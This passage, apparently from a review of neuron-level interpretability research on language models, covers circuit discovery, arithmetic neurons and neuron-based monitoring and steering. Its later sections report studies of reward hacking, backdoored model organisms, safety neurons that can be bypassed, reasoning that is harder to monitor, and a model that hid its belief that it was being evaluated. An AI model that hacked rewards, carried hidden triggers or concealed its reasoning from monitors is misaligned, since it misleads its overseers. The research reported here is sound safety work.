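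A pattern of activations therefore can't show by itself whether the model uses a combination as a feature. Cammarata now applies this point to the best-known image circuit offered as evidence of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, says that no later neuron responds to the combination, so the network wasn't storing a car there. Subtracting the Arabic feature did change the model's predictions, but it changed the activations of many neurons at once. To find out whether a model uses such a combination as a unit, researchers need to trace which later components respond to it.

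## Do small groups of neurons carry out whole computations?

A neuron that is hard to interpret alone may have a clear role within a group. Researchers therefore look for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour even when the rest are ablated. About 200 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are enough for a narrow task such as choosing between "is" and "are". A search over ten million prompts of ordinary text found small groups that explain part of the prediction for about one prompt in ten.

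### How researchers find and score a circuit

As in attribution, the search starts from a number m that summarises the behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of "are" and "is" after "The parents". Researchers then take three steps:

1. They estimate every neuron's influence on m with an attribution method and average the estimates over a set of training prompts.
2. They keep the k neurons with the highest scores. A neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice.
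3. On new prompts, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and measure m again.

Call the circuit C and the full model M, and let ∅ stand for the model with every neuron set to its average. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when only the circuit is intact:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness comes from the opposite ablation, in which the circuit's neurons take their averages and the others stay intact:

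completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 (despite the name, lower completeness is better). Suppose that m is 5 in the full model and 1 when every neuron is replaced by its average. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If m is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

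The faithfulness and completeness scores are both necessary because models contain backups. If two groups of neurons can each produce the behaviour without the other, each is faithful but incomplete. When the circuit consists only of neurons, the attention heads keep running, so the scores don't show that the neurons could produce the behaviour without the heads.

### Why neurons used to look worse

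*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used these scores to compare neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement. It tested four sentence structures, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it.

But Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, whether or not it followed a nonlinearity. Their feed-forward neurons were coordinates of the sublayer's output, where the axes are arbitrary because the residual stream can be rotated. A direction that distinguishes singular from plural is usually spread over many of these coordinates, so a circuit made of them has to be large.

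The counting also favored the feature circuits, because an autoencoder's reconstruction error counted as one unit even though it has as many coordinates as the vector being reconstructed. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair. When they removed the errors for the residual stream, performance dropped severely.

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B, selecting each circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and testing it on 40 others. Switching from sublayer outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Activations also worked better than outputs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The attribution scores help explain the difference. Scores for activations had more extreme values, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The important neurons were spread through the network, while nearly all the important output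 coordinates were in the last two layers.

Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. Using RelP instead eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The ranking of methods stayed the same when the researchers selected neurons without paired sentences.

Ordinary gradients can give very inaccurate attribution scores in deep models. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution scores with the actual effect of replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the scores and this effect was 0.006 using ordinary gradients and 0.956 using RelP. This test covered whole sublayers, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores are for individual neurons.

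Many neurons in the agreement circuits had plausible roles. In phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", important neurons at "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers and responded to grammatical number. One in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons were in later layers and often responded to verb forms or pronouns.

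### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had traced these steps in an Anthropic model using learned features. Arora and colleagues looked for them among the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

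They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores on this prompt, after excluding 12 that were active on almost everything. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The clusters matched the groups of features from the earlier study.

To test a cluster, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six clusters. For example, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of a different state. Adjusting the "state" cluster didn't change the top answer. For most of 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

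These results show that some neurons correspond to steps in the reasoning, but not that 23 neurons carry it out. The researchers chose the 23 partly because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 also had high scores. Steering a cluster doesn't test whether the clusters could do the reasoning without the model's other neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

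### Replacing the sublayer with a transcoder

Instead of looking for circuits among the existing neurons, some researchers replace the feed-forward sublayer with a transcoder, the learned imitation of a layer mentioned earlier. It usually has far more units than the sublayer has neurons but uses only a few at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda train it to minimise

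loss = ‖FeedForward(x) − T(x)‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where T(x) is the transcoder's output, each f is the activation of one feature, and λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts the sublayer's output from its input.

Each transcoder feature has an input vector e and an output vector d. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of feature j in a later layer is

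fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product is the same for every prompt, so researchers can examine the connection without running the model. With autoencoder features on either side of a sublayer, the connection runs through many neurons and their nonlinearities, so it changes from prompt to prompt. Ordinary neurons have fixed direct connections too, because aᵢ × (wᵢ · kⱼ) has the same form. A gated neuron has two such dot products, one for each input vector. Compared with neurons, a transcoder is therefore useful mainly if it needs fewer units or has clearer ones.

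Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. They ranked the features and neurons of one layer by how much their activations varied across 100 prompts, then kept only the top few. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do as well. But adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and the transcoder never fully matched the original model.

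This comparison doesn't rule out a small neuron circuit, because a neuron's activation can vary a lot without affecting the answer. Ranking neurons by attribution might have produced a shorter list. A transcoder also introduces its own errors, so an explanation of its features may leave out something the real sublayer does.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

Arithmetic is a useful test because researchers know which algorithms give the right answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5 percent of each layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Over 16 layers, this comes to 3,200 neurons.

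The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 was highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others responded to whether a number was even, for example, or to its remainder after division. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose that three neurons each add 1 to the score of every number that fits their rule:

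| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 165 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automated procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the prompts that fitted the rule. People had identified the rules by looking at the activation plots, so the procedure could miss patterns that people don't recognise.

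Ablation supported a causal role for these neurons. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on prompts that fitted the rule, and had less effect on other prompts. Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons together gave less support to the correct answer.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

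*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a more organised mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answers "What is six months after August?", it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses many of the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

To find these neurons, the researchers searched for directions in the hidden state that carry the result. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors pointed sufficiently along those directions. This gave 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2 percent of the layer. Of these, 16 also met the threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. Accuracy on addition depended heavily on the 28:

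| Neurons left intact in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| All 14,336 | 95% |
| All except the 28 | 24% |
| Only the 28 | 86% |

The neurons represent a number by its position on several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so the position gives the last digit. The number 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees and stands for 4, the last digit of 14. Circles with periods of 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100 provide the rest of the information. The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with one of these periods as the sum increases, and the neuron's output vector points along the matching circle.

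Adding angles requires multiplication, as in the formula

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

Gated neurons are suited to this because they multiply two dot products. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate vector that responds to one of the two numbers and an up vector that responds to the other. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this split helps the model combine the numbers.

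Their strongest evidence that the model computes 14 comes from copying the relevant part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60 percent of cases, the model then gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month in the original question, it gave the correct sum after the copying 63 percent of the time. The mistake often came later, when the model converted the number back to a month.

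The findings of Feucht and Nikankin conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to a sum's last digit follows a simple rule in Nikankin's sense, and 28 such neurons can work together as a reusable adding mechanism. The papers' neuron counts differ partly because their tests did. Nikankin and colleagues restricted 16 layers at once and used numbers up to 1,000, while Feucht and colleagues restricted one layer and used numbers up to 100. The 28 neurons carry out the addition step, but the model needs other layers to bring the numbers together and produce the answer. The set of 28 may also leave out some neurons for larger periods, because the remaining errors occurred mostly when both numbers were large.

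### Searching without choosing a task

In all of these studies, researchers picked the task before looking for neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked in the opposite direction at Goodfire. They looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were repeatedly important together, and only then asked what those neurons did:

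1. They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, with some smaller specialised collections. For each prompt, they used gradients to find the five most influential neurons per layer at the final token.
2. They built a graph that linked two neurons if both were influential on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
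3. A standard algorithm divided the graph into groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six levels of detail and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. They tested the groups on another ten million prompts.

They treated 17 neurons separately as "always on", because these were among the most influential on more than 20 percent of prompts. Each test set some neurons to zero in a chosen set of layers and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction:

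| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The last test excludes layers that the prediction doesn't depend on. If removing every neuron in a layer left the prediction unchanged, any group of neurons in that layer would appear sufficient.

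The search found thousands of groups that passed on some prompts. One group of nine neurons helps choose between "is" and "are" after "there", and another group of 32 closes parentheses. A third, with seven neurons, copies a name from earlier in the text. Without this group, the model predicted "location" instead of repeating the file name "Delta" from a passage about malware.

### Six neurons for "an"

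The best-studied group has six neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, a level at which the tokens the model had expected typically become almost 150 times less likely. For example, the top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial".

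Keeping only these six neurons and four always-on neurons, and setting the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers to zero, gave a median KL divergence of 0.053. Removing the six neurons as well raised it to 3.15, so the always-on neurons alone could not preserve the prediction.

To see how the neurons share the work, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. The other neurons in the six layers stayed at zero, apart from the always-on ones:

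| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Of the six neurons, the one in layer 14 performs best on its own, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Ablating the neurons one at a time would therefore not identify any of the six. Two of them do nearly as well as all six. Other groups are less redundant. In the group that copies names, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

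### What 10 percent coverage means

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts. The share was 8.7 percent when a single group had to account for at least four layers together, and 3.3 percent for at least twelve. Groups of up to 16 neurons covered 6.7 percent of prompts in at least one layer.

Some groups pass by chance because the researchers tried many groups and combinations of layers. To estimate how often this happens, they shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.9 percent of prompts and the shuffled ones about 3 percent. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the real groups' coverage, but it could account for almost a third of it. This comparison used the one-layer standard, so it doesn't show how many of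 the twelve-layer results could be due to chance.

Even when a prompt counts as covered, the small group of neurons only partly explains the model's prediction, because the other layers and all the attention heads keep working normally and the always-on neurons stay active in the tested layers. The 10.3 percent figure therefore doesn't show that small groups of neurons fully account for a tenth of the model's predictions.

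The other 90 percent of predictions may also have small circuits. The search can miss a group if its behaviour is rare in the text or if gradient-based estimates for its neurons are inaccurate. The algorithm also puts each neuron in only one group at each level of detail, although a neuron may contribute to several computations. A prediction can also fail the layer test because other layers compensate when the researchers empty the tested layers.

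The search also misses neurons that prepare information at earlier tokens, because it covers only the final one. In "2 + 5 =", neurons at the earlier positions may process the two numbers before attention brings them together. In factual recall, much of the important feed-forward work seems to happen at the subject's name. The search can find only the neurons that use this information at the end of the prompt.

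Most of the groups also do fairly simple jobs. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function and labelled 42.3 percent as completing common phrases, 19.5 percent as mainly adjusting the probability of particular tokens, and only 3.7 percent as performing retrieval or computation. These labels may contain mistakes, but they suggest that small groups are easiest to find for behaviours with a clear trigger and few acceptable continuations.

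Templated tasks have the same advantages. All the sentences in an agreement test have the same structure, and ablation replaces each ablated neuron's activation with its average over similar sentences. Those averages preserve what the sentences have in common, including that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found therefore have to supply only the difference between singular and plural. Producing the whole prediction could take many more.

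Some circuits work on more than the prompts researchers used to find them. The 28 addition neurons also mattered for questions with new wording, and the group for "an" worked on thousands of ordinary passages. But a question with an intermediate step, like the one about Dallas, can be worded in many ways in ordinary text, and a circuit traced on one wording may include neurons that matter only for that wording.

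## Can neuron activations help to check and change a model's behaviour?

Neurons can help to check and change a model's behaviour, and choosing them doesn't require labelled examples. When researchers have such examples, tools trained on them usually detect problems better than neurons do, but steer the model about equally well. Tools that read activations have become more important because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

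The main alternatives differ in what someone has to prepare before using them:

| Tool | Preparation | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A list of words | No |
| Similarity search | A query and a general model that turns text into vectors | No |
| Probe or text classifier | Training on examples | Yes |
| Steering vector | Texts with and without a trait | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training a dictionary on many activations | Not for the dictionary |
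| Neurons | Activating passages, descriptions and J-lens readings | No |

### Detecting harmful text

Keyword search flags any passage that contains a listed word, so it would flag a question about how to kill a frozen computer process and miss a threat that uses none of the listed words. Similarity search handles context better, but it can also match harmless passages on the same subject as the query. A neuron's input is the hidden state, in which attention has already combined each word with its context.

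Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than either kind of search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A Claude agent or a similarity search picked the neurons (see the section on methods).

This is better evidence than a good probe score that the information used to choose the neurons was useful. A probe fits a weight to each neuron, so it can do well even with random neurons, as in the hallucination studies. Without fitted weights, a badly chosen neuron remains a bad detector.

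Trained classifiers have an advantage over neurons because they learn from examples which texts to flag. A neuron for violence may be equally active on a threat and on a news report about an assault, but a classifier can learn to separate them. A neuron-based alarm also needs a threshold, and the obvious way to set one is with labelled text.

But a detector trained on labelled examples can fail on cases unlike them. The hallucination classifiers of Vaddi and Vaddi, for example, did little better than chance on unfamiliar kinds of task. Neurons are therefore most attractive for problems too new or too rare for anyone to have collected examples.

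For a known problem, a trained probe is often the better choice. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

The compute needed hardly affects the choice between a probe and a neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on one hidden state adds 4,096 multiplications per token, while reading a neuron adds none because the model already computes its activation. The model itself needs billions of multiplications per token.

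### Steering with output vectors

Researchers often make a steering vector by recording hidden states on texts with and without a trait, such as politeness, and subtracting one average from the other:

v = average h with the trait − average h without it

Adding a multiple of v to the hidden state then strengthens the trait. Shone and Dunlap instead used the output vectors of selected neurons, which are already in the model's weights, and found that these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods.

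Another option is to multiply the neuron's activation, which confines the change to text where the neuron is already active. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 3 on legal text and 0 on recipes:

| Intervention | Added on legal text | Added on recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3w at every token | 3w | 3w |
| Double the activation | 3w | 0 |

Doubling has fewer side effects on unrelated text, but it can't introduce a concept where the neuron is inactive.

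Strong steering often damages a model's writing. The *Neuron Persona Library* generated 1,891,603 replies in 884,736 trials, because it retried up to three times with weaker steering when a reply was incoherent. At least 38 percent of the trials must have begun with an incoherent reply. Of the replies it kept, 35,074 were off-topic.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

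Their first steering direction came from a published probe for detecting backdoored models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. These experiments didn't use individual neurons, but they show that a direction that detects a problem may be useless for removing it. They also show that matching trained steering methods is a modest achievement on problems where those methods fail.

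### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. It changes the weights but doesn't reorder the neurons, so neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the fine-tuned model is a modified version of the neuron at the same position in the base model. Researchers can therefore compare the two models neuron by neuron. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each model would not give such a match, because they could learn different features in a different order.

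Suppose that a neuron has activation a and output vector w in the base model, and a′ and w′ in the fine-tuned one. The change in its contribution splits into two parts:

a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The first part comes from a change in how active the neuron is, and the second from a change in the vector it adds. For example, if a = 1, w = (2, 0), a′ = 3 and w′ = (2, 0.2), the contribution changes by (4, 0.6), of which the first part is (4, 0) and the second is (0, 0.6). In this case, fine-tuning has mostly made the neuron more active without giving it a new function.

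Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. If so, descriptions of the base model's neurons remain useful after fine-tuning. But a changed activation doesn't show which part of the model fine-tuning changed, because changes in an earlier layer may have altered the hidden state that the neuron receives. Comparing the neuron's input weights in the two models can help to show whether the neuron itself changed.

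They tested this approach on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known problem so that researchers can check whether an auditing method finds it. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. In these models, neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

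Some of the auditing methods worked from the model's weights, which is particularly useful for finding backdoors because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never write a prompt that sets off the behaviour. However, these methods require access to the base model's weights. Model organisms may also be easier to audit than ordinary models, whose later training usually changes many behaviours at once.

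Auditors can also compare hidden states without choosing neurons. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes earlier audits that used the J-lens on two deliberately misaligned models. The readings included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the model that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. Comparing readings from before and after training can show which concepts became more prominent, but not which neurons added them.

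### Neurons associated with safety training

Comparing activations can also show how safety training works. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared activations to find "safety neurons", which made up about 5 percent of the neurons in several models. The paper tested their causal role by replacing only these neurons' activations with those of a safer version of the model, which restored much of the safe behaviour.

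In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, five percent of the neurons would be about 23,000, so the result narrows the search but still leaves a person with a long list to check.

Changing these safety neurons also has side effects, because many of them were important for helpfulness too, although the neurons important for reasoning were distinct. When the researchers set the shared neurons to the activations associated with helpfulness training, safety declined. Using the activations from safety training reduced helpfulness. They propose this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that can accompany safety training. The overlap matters less for monitoring, which leaves the activations unchanged. The same study used safety neurons to predict whether a response would contain harmful content before the model began to write it.

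*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025), by contrast, reports that safety neurons make up less than 1 percent of all parameters, differ between languages, and are mostly in attention layers. It uses "neuron" for more than feed-forward units, so its figure isn't comparable with the 5 percent. Because safety neurons differ between languages, a monitor built from English prompts may miss harmful requests in other languages.

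*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that neurons associated with refusal already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, before safety training.

### Investigating a wrong answer

Neuron descriptions can also help explain a single puzzling answer. Transluce's Monitor interface shows which neurons are active, groups them by description and lets the user suppress a group. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt describes using it to investigate why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11.

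A commenter on Transluce's launch announcement tried a similar approach with a spelling question. Llama had answered that "berry" has no r's. The interface showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" can stand for rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two.

One corrected answer is weak evidence that the rupee neurons caused the mistake. Suppressing any large group of active neurons might change an uncertain answer, and two is a likely guess. A better test would also suppress other, equally active neurons for comparison, and would use many words, including some that Llama already counted correctly. Still, the interface gave the commenter a specific hypothesis to test.

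### Advantages and costs

Researchers can work with neurons without training a second network, and the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the sublayer's output. Tigges and colleagues argue that this lets researchers study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy". A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, leaves a reconstruction error. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the hidden state at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually worsened the model's next-token predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

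That estimate is extrapolated from the autoencoders of 2024. It matters more for explaining a model than for monitoring or steering it. Monitoring can use an autoencoder's features without replacing the model's hidden state, and steering can add one feature's direction to the original hidden state. In both cases, reconstruction errors matter mainly if the autoencoder lacks the relevant feature.

Finding out what neurons mean also takes computing power. To fit a J-lens, researchers run one forward pass for each prompt, plus one backward pass per prompt for each coordinate of the hidden state. For a model of width 4,096 and 1,000 prompts, that is about 4.1 million backward passes, although researchers can run many at once and need to fit the lens only once per model.

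Describing neurons also costs money. At Choi and colleagues' price per neuron, describing the neurons in the largest Llama 3 model would cost about $308,000, not counting the higher cost of running a larger model. Public collections reduce the need to repeat this work. As of November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 8.6 million neurons across nine models.

The descriptions can also mislead. For example, a search of descriptions alone would miss the "John" neuron, and steering it with the wrong sign would suppress the name. Several neurons can also carry the same signal, so an edit may need to cover the whole group. This redundancy can help detection, because the neurons can compensate for one another's errors.

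### Explaining complex behaviour

Detecting harmful text is much easier than explaining why an AI agent broke a rule in the middle of a long task. Even on short prompts, the fuller circuits that Arora and colleagues found were too large for a person to interpret easily. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would involve nearly 3 billion activations, based on the number of neurons per token that inneratom-ai measured in the largest Gemma 3 model.

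Attribution can reduce this number, but the investigator first has to choose an output to explain. In a long task, the decision to break a rule may have formed gradually, so there may be no single token to examine. AI research agents could read far more neurons than a person, but the description tests by Tigges and colleagues measured how well agents described individual neurons, not whether the descriptions together explained a complex decision.

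Two interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Neither team singles out neurons as the reason, and the change also affects work on learned features.

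Tools that produce sentences may suit such investigations better. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. On a benchmark for auditing a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with these autoencoders did better than the baselines, sometimes without seeing the model's training data. But the method requires training two more copies of the language model, and this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. An investigator could test an explanation by ablating the neurons that seem to support it and checking whether the behaviour changes.
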